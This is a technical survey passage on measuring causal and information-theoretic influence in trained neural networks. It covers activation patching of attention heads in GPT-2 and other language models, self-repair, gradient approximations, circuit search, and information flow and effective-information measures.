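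Joint flow also requires choosing the right set of inputs. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1. Any single bit or pair has zero flow, because the remaining bits leave Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the set of all three has a flow of 1 bit. Variance analysis has the same difficulty if we check interactions term by term. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) notes that d inputs have 2^d − 1 Sobol indices, which is over a million for 20 inputs, and that practitioners rarely estimate interactions beyond pairs. If we stopped at pairs for the three bits, every index would be zero.

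The total Sobol index avoids this search, because it needs only one calculation per input and is 1 for each of the three bits. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) recommends comparing it with the first-order index, since a large gap indicates strong interactions. The gap shows that averaging over the other inputs has hidden some of an input's influence, but not which inputs interact. Information flow works equally well here if all the other inputs are held fixed, giving 1 bit for each input.

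None of this detects the cancelling paths. X and M always match in normal operation, so setting them jointly to pairs that occur gives Y = 0 every time, and their joint flow is zero. The total index is also zero, because redrawing X changes M as well and leaves Y unchanged. Zero is the correct total effect here because X doesn't affect the output in any run, whereas in the exclusive-or it affects the output in every run and only the averaging hides it. To find the two paths, we have to give M a value that doesn't match X, or cut one of the arrows into Y.

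## How reliable are indirect effects measured inside trained language models?

Activation patching is the standard way to measure how much of an input's effect passes through one component of a trained language model. It requires two inputs, a component to swap, and a score for the output.

A common test is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt might keep the sentence but use three different names, so no name repeats. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw number a model gives a word before converting its outputs to probabilities. We run the model on both prompts and store the activations. We then rerun it on one prompt, replace one attention head's output with its stored value from the other prompt, and record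 the change in the score.

In mediation terms, the prompt is the cause, the head is the mediator and the score is the outcome. The patched run gives the exact nested counterfactual for that pair of prompts. Some researchers insert zeros or an average over many prompts instead. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that no input produces such an average, so the result doesn't correspond to a pure indirect effect or to a mediated interaction.

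### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 study of gender bias with popularizing causal scores for individual components. In that study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the neurons and attention heads of pre-trained transformers such as GPT-2 as mediators. They explain in the conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, that they took this approach because many earlier methods could show that a hidden representation contained some information, but not whether the model used it.

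The study used three datasets that measure a model's sensitivity to grammatical gender. In one, the two inputs differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues report that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, that different components amplified or repressed them, and that they could be split into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the mediators.

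Vig and colleagues assumed there was no mediated interaction, and patching the attention heads in either direction did give nearly the same results on the pronoun dataset.

How concentrated effects appear may also depend on how we measure them. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each MLP (the block of neurons in a transformer layer) contributes to toxic text in two small language models. They reweighted ordinary prompts instead of patching matched pairs, so conversation topic can confound the estimates by affecting both the prompt and the chance of a toxic reply. After they adjusted for topic, the estimated contributions were spread over more MLPs. The experiments are preliminary. They used only three topic clusters with similar rates of toxicity, and the team had not yet tested whether disabling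 the identified MLPs reduces toxicity. The method also assumes that any prompt could occur with any activation, which they acknowledge may be false when the prompt determines the activations.

### Two directions of patching

We can patch in either direction. Taking the corrupted prompt as the baseline, the two versions are:

- Denoising: run the corrupted prompt and insert the component's clean activation. The gain in the score is the pure indirect effect.
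- Noising: run the clean prompt and insert the component's corrupted activation. The loss in the score is the total indirect effect.

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the mediated interaction. Denoising therefore detects a backup such as max(X, M) but misses a multiplication gate, and noising does the reverse.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that an interaction can arise for every component of a transformer. Every head has a bypass, which consists of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. When we patch a head with its output from another prompt, the bypass still reflects the original prompt, and later layers receive the sum of the two. Because those layers are nonlinear, the effect of the head's output can depend on the bypass.

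Let δ_M be the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, and let δ_B be the difference in everything that bypasses the head. The interaction is

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream. The average covers the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the clean run, the corrupted run and the two patched runs. The formula follows from comparing the effect of swapping the head at the two settings of the bypass. Each effect is a slope added up along δ_M, and the second derivatives give the change in that slope as the bypass moves along δ_B. If the stream were a single number z and the score were z², for example, the interaction would be 2δ_Mδ_B.

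The interaction is therefore zero if the head or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers add the two contributions. It tends to be small when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested this on six IOI heads by gradually moving the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Interactions are much rarer in transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr. Researchers use these compiled models to test methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behavior. Of the 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark collection, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component or input pair. A method can therefore do well on these models even if it can't handle the interactions in trained ones.

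### How much the rankings change

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their average effect in each direction and compared the two rankings. They used exact patching on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

| Task | Rank correlation |
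|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than: "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 32 changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | 0.509 |

Correlations were even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with replaced names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

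The value of 0.603 for gender bias is compatible with the near-equality that Vig and colleagues found if most heads have effects close to zero, because tiny differences can then change their order. For the same reason, a low correlation over all the heads doesn't show that the top of the ranking is unreliable. Checking the top requires looking at individual heads.

IOI in GPT-2 small is a good test case because Wang and colleagues had already mapped its circuit by hand. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and tested them individually and in groups. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, while negative name movers favor the wrong name. The researchers found backup name movers by disabling the name movers. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from it. The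 table shows average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head's rank in parentheses. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
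| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising and denoising rank even the most important heads differently. The most important head under noising ranks 133rd under denoising. L9H6 has the second-largest denoising effect, but corrupting it in the clean run raises the score, so a noising study would classify it as harmful.

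Neither the top 26 heads under denoising nor the top 26 under noising include the whole circuit. The denoising list leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads on its own has almost no effect. The noising list includes all nine, but some of the name movers and backups rank far below the top 26.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction. If we corrupt the prompt only by swapping the two names, a name still repeats in both prompts, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 under noising. Effects also vary so much between prompts that, for 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs exceeds its mean. A head's mean effect may therefore describe a particular prompt poorly even when the mean has little sampling error.

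Researchers who list important components therefore need to state the direction of patching and the corrupted prompts they used. They can also report the interaction, which requires only one more patched run per component. A large interaction indicates that the component's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

### Effects of groups

Researchers usually measure components one at a time but draw conclusions about a whole circuit. The effect of corrupting several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads has over 67 million such subsets.

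Corrupting the 26 circuit heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on the state of the circuit. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, because they then push the output toward the wrong name.

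Testing components one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. In the greater-than task, disabling one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and disabling another lowers it by 0.517. Disabling both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

The sign of a head's own interaction suggests its role but doesn't establish it. Four backup heads that behave like name movers have negative interactions, as we would expect if other heads can do their work. But when Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the noising effects of three of those backups barely changed. Another backup, L10H2, had a small interaction of −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. We have to disable components together to find out which one backs up which.

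### Self-repair

Backup behavior also affects whole layers. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. In their study, the layer itself is the cause, not a mediator of the prompt's effect.

"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output straight into logits with the model's own final step, holding the normalization fixed. It measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts (resample ablation) and letting later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should eliminate its direct contribution and might also damage later layers.

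Ablating a layer can understate its direct effect on the model's favored word, because later layers compensate in two ways. After one attention layer is ablated, a later attention layer often contributes more to the word, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also normally lower the word's logit, and they lower it less when the layer promoting the word is ablated. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly adds 1 to the logit and later layers restore 0.7, ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3.

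At layer 23 of 32, downstream compensation was also roughly linear in the layer's direct effect, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation at this layer came from the MLPs, so "self-repair" often means that a component stopped suppressing the answer, not that a backup produced it. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because later layers use their output.

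An earlier hypothesis attributed backup behavior to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the behavior in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

A small total effect therefore doesn't show that a layer contributed little on a normal run. The total effect still correctly predicts what happens if we remove the layer, which is what someone pruning a model needs to know.

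### Gradient approximations

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt pair. Attribution patching avoids this by using the slope of the score. For a component with clean activation m and corrupted activation m′, it estimates the change in the score as

(m′ − m) · ∂Y/∂m.

One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all components at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a version of this method for the connections between components.

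The estimate is accurate if the score changes along a nearly straight line between the two activations. Large swaps and sharp nonlinearities make it fail in both directions:

- If Y = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which levels off at 0 and 1, changing m from 10 to −10 lowers Y by almost exactly 1. The slope at m = 10 is nearly zero, so the estimated drop is only 0.001.
- If Y = max(0, m), changing m from 1 to −3 lowers Y by 1. The slope at m = 1 is 1, so the estimated drop is 4.

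Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. If only the component changes, the average gives the exact patching effect, up to numerical error. If we instead move the whole input from one prompt to the other, the bypass changes too. For the multiplication gate, the slope with respect to M then rises from 0 to 1, so the average gives M an effect of 0.5, whereas exact denoising gives 0 and exact noising gives 1. Kawakami and Tian's cumulative effects split the interaction equally in the same way.

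Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) write in *Slaying the Hydra* that first-order approximations discard interactions altogether. This is true for groups of components, because the estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates. But the slope for a single component depends on whether we take it in the clean or the corrupted run, so it can reflect some of the component's interaction with the bypass.

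### Searching for groups instead of single components

*Slaying the Hydra* proposes a way to include interactions without testing every group, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, her throw does make a difference. A variable held fixed for this purpose is called a witness.

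Witnesses are downstream components held at their original values so that they can't compensate for an intervention. In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the primary name movers (0.14). Averaging over different choices of witnesses reverses this, giving 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries.

There are too many possible groups and witnesses to test them all, so the paper introduces a search method, JuntaLearner. Each head has a trainable number that determines how likely the method is to choose it. At every step, the method draws several groups of heads, patches each group as a unit, and may pin some downstream heads. It then adjusts the numbers to favor groups with larger effects. The groups start large to expose effects that appear only when several heads change together, then shrink to help separate the important heads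 from the rest. Finally, the method ranks the heads by the gradients it recorded during training.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks each. They used three scores:

- Faithfulness is the share of task performance that remains after patching every head outside the circuit.
- Kill is the share lost after patching the circuit itself.
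- Net is the kill score minus the average damage the same patch does to other tasks.

Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits, and higher is better. The table shows the means over the 15 combinations of model and task, and the lowest net score. "Signed" rankings put heads with large negative effects at the bottom, and "magnitude" rankings put them near the top.

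| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen per task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Exact noising, magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
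| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is only 0.01 ahead of signed exact noising on kill and net, and level with it on faithfulness. Its lead is larger when the best settings are chosen for each task and score, but that selection favors it. Ranking by sign instead of magnitude improves exact noising by 0.07 to 0.09, far more than switching from signed exact noising to JuntaLearner with standard settings.

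Witnesses didn't account for most of the improvement. Pinning all the eligible downstream heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Training on groups of heads that got smaller, instead of on single heads throughout, improved all three scores on every model. Training on groups already exposes some of the interactions that pinning exposes, because a component and its backup can fall in the same group.

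How JuntaLearner compares with Matryoshka Attribution, another trained method, depends partly on which score is used. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, the intervention used to measure faithfulness, whereas JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, the intervention used to measure kill. On a separate public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner again did better on kill and net, while Matryoshka Attribution recovered performance with smaller circuits but often overshot the original model's.

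The gradient methods do worse on average than exact noising, although on GPT-2 small, signed EAP scores within a few hundredths of it on nearly every test. Adding integrated gradients lowers the averages further. On Qwen3, the version with integrated gradients matches the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score is negative in three. It often selects the same heads for different tasks, which suggests it finds heads the model needs in general. These scores measure the quality of the resulting circuits, so they don't show how closely each estimate matches the exact patching effect.

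JuntaLearner is also faster than exact patching on the largest model, because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the slowest Llama task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower.

### Interventional indirect effects

Statisticians have another way to handle several mediators, which doesn't require knowing the order in which they affect one another. Interventional indirect effects replace each mediator's own counterfactual value with a random draw. We switch one mediator from its distribution under one setting of the cause to its distribution under another, hold the others fixed, and record the change in the average output. The effects satisfy

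total effect = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects + residual,

where the residual covers influence that depends on how the mediators vary together.

The residual can equal the total effect. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are independent fair bits when X = 0 but copies of the same fair bit when X = 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the average of Y from 0.5 to 0. Each mediator is a fair bit under both settings, so both indirect effects are zero and the residual is −0.5. The terms add up to the total effect, but the decomposition assigns none of it to either mediator.

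In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use these effects to train explanations as well as to evaluate them. They keep the early layers of a trained network and add a new module that represents named concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. The output depends only on these concept representations, so the direct effect is zero by design. Training penalizes the module if changing an absent concept alters the output, if the present concepts don't produce the right output, or if the concepts' separate contributions don't sum to their combined effect. The last penalty discourages interactions between concepts, which is possible only because the researchers build the module themselves.

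One way to evaluate a model is to compare inputs that differ in one concept and switch the concept representations from one group of inputs to the other, one at a time. Averaging each representation's contribution over all possible orders, as Shapley values do, makes the contributions add up exactly to the total effect. But the average hides how the concepts interact. Two concepts each receive half the effect whether both are necessary or either one is sufficient.

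In a faithful explanation, most of the effect should pass through concepts that are present. In the aircraft task, the share that did so was 94.5% for the new module with the extra penalties, 88.1% for the same module without them, and 50.0% for an earlier concept-based method that predicted the concepts almost as accurately. In a driving game, the shares were 89.8%, 87.5% and 33.1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the module's design, and the penalties add only 6.4 and 2.3 percentage points. The new module imitated the driving policy less closely than the earlier method (mean squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015), although Rountree and colleagues report that both could complete the task.

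These percentages describe the new module, which replaces the original network's final computation. They don't measure how much influence the same concepts had in the original network, where the output could also depend on information that no named concept represents.

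## Has node-based information flow been validated on trained networks?

One way to validate a measure of influence on a trained network is to check that it recovers a known effect, as Goyal and colleagues did with classifiers whose true reliance on a concept they could compute. Another is to check whether it predicts the result of a separate intervention, such as removing a unit. A measure that passes both checks may still not be worth using, so it also has to do better than simpler measures such as the average causal effect.

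O'Shaughnessy and colleagues applied Ay and Polani's information flow to trained image classifiers. Other researchers have tested related quantities, which they computed either from observed activations without intervention or after replacing a layer's activations with uniform noise.

### Training a generator to maximize information flow

In the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the classifier under study stays fixed while a generator learns to produce images for it. The generator's latent factors form two groups. The causal factors α should influence the classifier, and the remaining factors β describe everything else about the image. Training maximizes

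C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

C is the information flow from α to the class label Y. D measures how closely the distribution of the generated images g(α, β) matches that of the real images X, and λ balances C against D. Without D, the generator could increase the flow by producing images unlike any in the dataset.

To estimate C in the image experiments, each training step draws about 100 values of α and combines each one with 25 values of β. The classifier's average output over the 25 resulting images gives the label's distribution for that value of α, and the information flow is calculated from these distributions. The method needs the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator, but it doesn't need concept labels for the images.

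The user also has to choose λ and the number of factors. The paper's procedure starts with no causal factors and adds ordinary factors until the generated images stop improving. It then converts ordinary factors into causal ones, one at a time, and raises λ after each conversion until the images are about as good as before. It stops when the flow levels off.

### A proof for a linear classifier

The paper proves that the objective finds the right answer in a simple case. The data are independent standard normal variables, and the classifier returns

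P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(aᵀx),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and the vector a points straight across the decision boundary. The generator is linear, with one causal factor that moves points along a direction w. The other factors move points along other directions, and all the directions have the same fixed length. The best generator aligns w with a and makes every other direction parallel to the boundary. The argument has three steps:

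- The generated points are symmetric around the boundary, so Y has an entropy of 1 bit whatever directions the generator uses. The flow therefore depends only on how much uncertainty remains once we know α.
- Fixing α leaves a cloud of points. The label is most predictable if α moves this cloud straight across the boundary and the cloud's own spread runs parallel to the boundary.
- The generated data match the real data best when all the directions are perpendicular to one another, which this arrangement allows. The two terms of the objective therefore never conflict, and the result holds for any positive λ.

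The proof confirms that the objective works as intended, but it gives no reason to prefer information flow to the average causal effect or the first-order variance. In this model, P(Y = 1 | α) = Φ(kα), where k depends on the generator's directions. The information flow, the average causal effect (the difference between the average outputs at α = −1 and α = 1) and the first-order variance (the variance of the average output) all increase with |k|, so maximizing any of them would give the same direction.

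A second example uses a classifier that gives a high probability to Y = 1 only when a point satisfies two conditions, one on each coordinate. The generator has only two factors, both causal. When λ is small, both factors point along the diagonal where the classifier's output changes most, and neither matches one of the conditions. Increasing λ separates them, because two factors with the same direction can't reproduce data that spread equally in every direction. But once the factors are exactly perpendicular, rotating both together changes neither the joint flow nor the match to the data, so the objective doesn't single out the two directions that correspond to the classifier's conditions.

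### Digits and clothing

The first image experiment used a convolutional network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The selection procedure gave one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the classifier's output, while the digit's slant and thickness stayed about the same. Changing the other factors changed slant and thickness but not the output. In a similar experiment with the digits 1, 4 and 9, changing one causal factor gradually closed the top of a 4 to make a 9.

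O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared these results with four methods that highlight important pixels, including LIME and integrated gradients. A highlighted pixel can't show whether the classifier responds to the shape of a loop or the thickness of the line, because the same pixels contain both. The O'Shaughnessy method can distinguish them because it uses a generator, and any other measure of influence that used the same generator could do so too.

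The second, quantitative experiment used a network that classified pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. Information flow to the classifier's output was large from the generator's two causal factors and small from its four other factors. The researchers then encoded each validation image as a set of factors, replaced one factor with a random value, generated a new image and classified it. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal factor and barely changed when they replaced any of the others.

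Training maximized flow from the causal factors, so high flow from them is not independent evidence. Training also discourages flow from the other factors, since any uncertainty they add to the label reduces C.

The accuracy test is stronger because it starts from real images with known labels. It also changes one factor while keeping the image's others, as in the redrawing experiment for the total Sobol index, so it can detect a factor whose influence depends on the others and cancels out in that factor's own flow. Replacing the four ordinary factors barely affected accuracy, so none of them had a large hidden influence on the predicted class. However, the test used the same generator, which was trained to concentrate the influence in two factors. The six factors also fall into two well-separated groups, so the test can't show whether the amount of flow predicts the size of an effect.

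The paper argues against using the average causal effect and the analysis of variance but doesn't compare its method with either experimentally. A fair comparison would keep the generator and change only C, for example to the variance of the average class probabilities. Since the flow to a label is positive exactly when those averages vary, the two objectives might well find similar factors.

The paper does give one practical use for the size of the flow. A large value guarantees that someone who knows only the causal factors can usually predict the label, which indicates that the generator is complex enough to explain the classifier. For example, with two equally likely classes and a flow of 0.9 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 5% of the time. But explained variance can provide the same guarantee. If the causal factors explain 90% of the variance of the same label, coded as 0 or 1,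 the best guess is also wrong at most 5% of the time.

### Following a message through a network

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested a different kind of information flow against a separate intervention. They wanted to know whether passive recordings could help neuroscientists decide where to stimulate a brain, and used artificial networks because such recordings of whole brain circuits are rare.

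Their flow concerns a message M, a variable outside the network such as an applicant's sex. It measures how much information a unit V carries about M:

F(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S),

where S can be any set of units in the same layer, including the empty set. The maximum is needed because two units can carry the message jointly even if neither carries it alone. If one unit is a random bit and another is the exclusive-or of that bit and M, each has a flow of 1 bit once we know the other. For a connection, the researchers multiply the unit's flow by the absolute value of the connection's weight, a choice they call heuristic.

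Unlike Ay and Polani's flow, the message-based flow involves no intervention and doesn't refer to the output, so it can't establish influence by itself. Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples:

- A unit can carry full information about M but have outgoing weights of zero. Removing it then changes nothing.
- A unit W can be independent of M but control whether M gets through. Suppose M is 0 or 1 and the next unit computes max(0, M + W). It passes M on when W is 0 and blocks it when W is below −1. Removing W changes how the output depends on M, even though W has no flow about M.

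Since theory can't rule out such cases, they examined how well the flow predicts the effects of pruning in practice.

The researchers trained small classifiers on biased data and followed two messages, the true label, which makes accurate predictions possible, and a protected attribute, which can lead to bias. One dataset was synthetic, with two biased features and one unbiased one. Another used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The researchers sampled the records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. The last dataset contained handwritten digits, which the network sorted into two groups, one for 4s and 9s and one for 5s and 8s. The protected attribute was whether the digit was even, and 9s and 8s were twice as common as 4s and 5s.

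For each dataset and architecture, they trained 100 networks from different starting weights. They then removed one connection at a time and measured the change in the output's accuracy or bias. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and this change. A negative correlation means removing connections with more flow tended to cause larger drops. The columns follow successive sets of connections from input to output, but the digit network's first column starts at its first hidden layer.

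| Network and message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | – | – | – |
| Synthetic, bias | −0.47 | −0.03 | – | – | – |
| Census, one hidden layer, accuracy | −0.77 | −0.11 | – | – | – |
| Census, one hidden layer, bias | −0.52 | −0.18 | – | – | – |
| Census, two hidden layers, accuracy | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 | – | – |
| Census, two hidden layers, bias | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | – | – |
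| Digits, accuracy | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Digits, bias | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

The flow predicted the effect of pruning moderately to well in the early layers of the census networks. The strongest correlation, −0.77, corresponds to 59% of the variance in that effect. In the last layer of every network, the relationship was weak or absent. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output units, which represent the same binary answer, so removing a connection to one leaves the other intact.

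Correlations were close to zero throughout the digit network, which had five hidden layers of six units. The researchers suggest that no single connection matters much in a network that size. If so, the measure may need to predict the effects of removing groups of connections before it is useful for modern networks.

The correlations also partly reflect the weights, because a connection's flow includes its weight, and removing a larger weight tends to have a larger effect whatever information the connection carries. The experiments don't compare the flow with the weight alone.

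**Reducing bias.** Another experiment avoids this problem for whole units, because their ranking doesn't use weights. The researchers gradually weakened the units with the highest ratio of flow about the protected attribute to flow about the label. They did the same with connections, though that ranking includes the weight. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average while accuracy fell by only 2. When they reversed the ratio and weakened the parts most important for accuracy, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose.

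On the smaller census network, a control that weakened randomly chosen units gave results between those of the two rankings, as we would expect if the flow contains information about the effects of pruning. On the census data, weakening whole units also worked better than weakening individual connections.

So an observed information measure can help choose where to intervene in a small network. This result doesn't validate Ay and Polani's information flow, which the researchers didn't compute. The experiment's design would be useful for testing that flow, though, because pruning is separate from the measurement and random pruning gives a baseline.

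### Feeding a layer uniform noise

Effective information does involve an intervention. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* sets every unit in a layer to an independent, uniformly random value, then measures the mutual information between that layer and the next by dividing each activation's range into bins. The result describes a layer's influence on the next layer, not on the network's output, and doesn't depend on any dataset.

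For a single connection, effective information rises with the weight and then falls. When the weight is near zero, the receiving unit barely responds to the input. When the weight is very large, a sigmoid unit is near its limit for most inputs, so we can infer little about the input from its value. Effective information peaks at a weight of e (about 2.72) for a sigmoid unit, about 1.31 for a tanh unit and 1 for a ReLU unit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its decline presumably comes from the limited range of the bins. The message-based flow, by contrast, grows in proportion to the weight.

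When several connections lead to the same unit, their signals can interfere. The paper therefore splits effective information into two parts:

effective information = sensitivity − degeneracy.

Sensitivity is the sum of the effective information of every connection measured in isolation. Degeneracy is how far the layer's effective information falls below that sum because its connections overlap. Suppose a unit is 1 if at least one of two input bits is 1. Either input would determine the unit completely if it were the only one connected, so each contributes 1 bit and the sensitivity is 2 bits. With both inputs connected, the effective information is only 0.81 bits, so the degeneracy is 1.19 bits.

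The researchers tracked these quantities while small networks learned to classify either handwritten digits or flowers from the Iris dataset. To make the calculation feasible, they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4. They trained each kind of network three times. Effective information changed most when the training loss fell fastest, and it was roughly constant once the networks began to overfit.

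The digit networks' layers also developed more distinct combinations of sensitivity and degeneracy than the flower networks' did. Unnecessary hidden layers added to the digit network changed little during training. The paper suggests the differences between layers may help networks generalize to new data.

These results show that effective information changes as a network learns, but they don't test whether it measures influence correctly. Effective information is a function of the weights, which usually change most when the loss falls fastest. Many other functions of the weights, including their average size, could show the same pattern. The experiments don't remove layers or units to see whether effective information predicts how much performance drops, and the link to generalization remains a hypothesis.

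### Isolating joint effects

Effective information for a whole layer includes the joint influence of several units, which the flow from a single unit misses. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* isolates this joint influence by measuring the information between each input unit and each output unit while the whole layer receives noise, then subtracting the sum from the layer's effective information. For an exclusive-or unit, the pairs contribute nothing, so the difference is 1 bit. The digit networks developed larger differences during training than the flower networks did.

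But the difference can be negative. If two output units copy the same input bit, the layer transmits 1 bit, while the two pairs add up to 2 bits, so the difference is −1. If the layer also contained a separate exclusive-or unit, the difference would be zero, which would hide the joint effect.

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) avoids this by treating all the outputs as one target:

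synergy = effective information of all the inputs − sum of the effective information of each input.

In the combined layer, the inputs together transmit 2 bits. The copied input transmits 1 bit by itself and each exclusive-or input transmits none, so the synergy is 1 bit. The paper proves that synergy can't be negative when the variables are discrete. Uniform noise makes the inputs independent, so any dependence between them appears only once we know the output. The synergy equals the amount of that dependence.

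For a unit that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, the effective information is 0.81 bits. Each input contributes 0.31 bits alone, which leaves 0.19 bits of synergy. The method can treat a group of inputs as a single part. Splitting that group adds its internal synergy to the previous total, so researchers can start with coarse groups and split only the interesting ones.

A positive synergy doesn't show that every input in the set matters. If the output is the exclusive-or of A and B, the synergy of A, B and an irrelevant input C is still 1 bit. To find out which inputs interact, we have to compare the set's synergy with that of its subsets.

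The paper tests the decomposition on systems with known equations. Among six Boolean networks with eight nodes each, synergy was highest in the one that used only parity functions, which generalize the exclusive-or. A fully connected network whose nodes only copied signals had very little. In a continuous system, the output was

α sin(X₂X₃) + (1 − α)X₂ + noise.

As α increased from 0 to 1, the synergy rose from about zero to most of the effective information. X₃ by itself had almost no effective information at any setting, as it should. The paper also applies the method to a trained model that forecasts air quality and reports interpretable links between monitoring stations. The tests with known equations are better evidence for the measure, because a link can look reasonable even if the model doesn't use it.

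### Neural networks with known computations

Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network whose weights they set by hand. *The Tangled Web They Weave* does this for a method that suppresses groups of neurons and checks for significant changes in others. To keep the activations realistic, the method changes the input until the chosen neurons switch off, instead of setting them to zero directly.

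The handcrafted networks identified which quarter of a plane a point was in. In one, four neurons detected whether each coordinate was positive or negative. The method's strongest links in this network connected the neuron for each quarter with the two detectors it needed. The pairwise links also agreed with those of three existing methods for finding circuits, wherever both kinds of method could represent a link.

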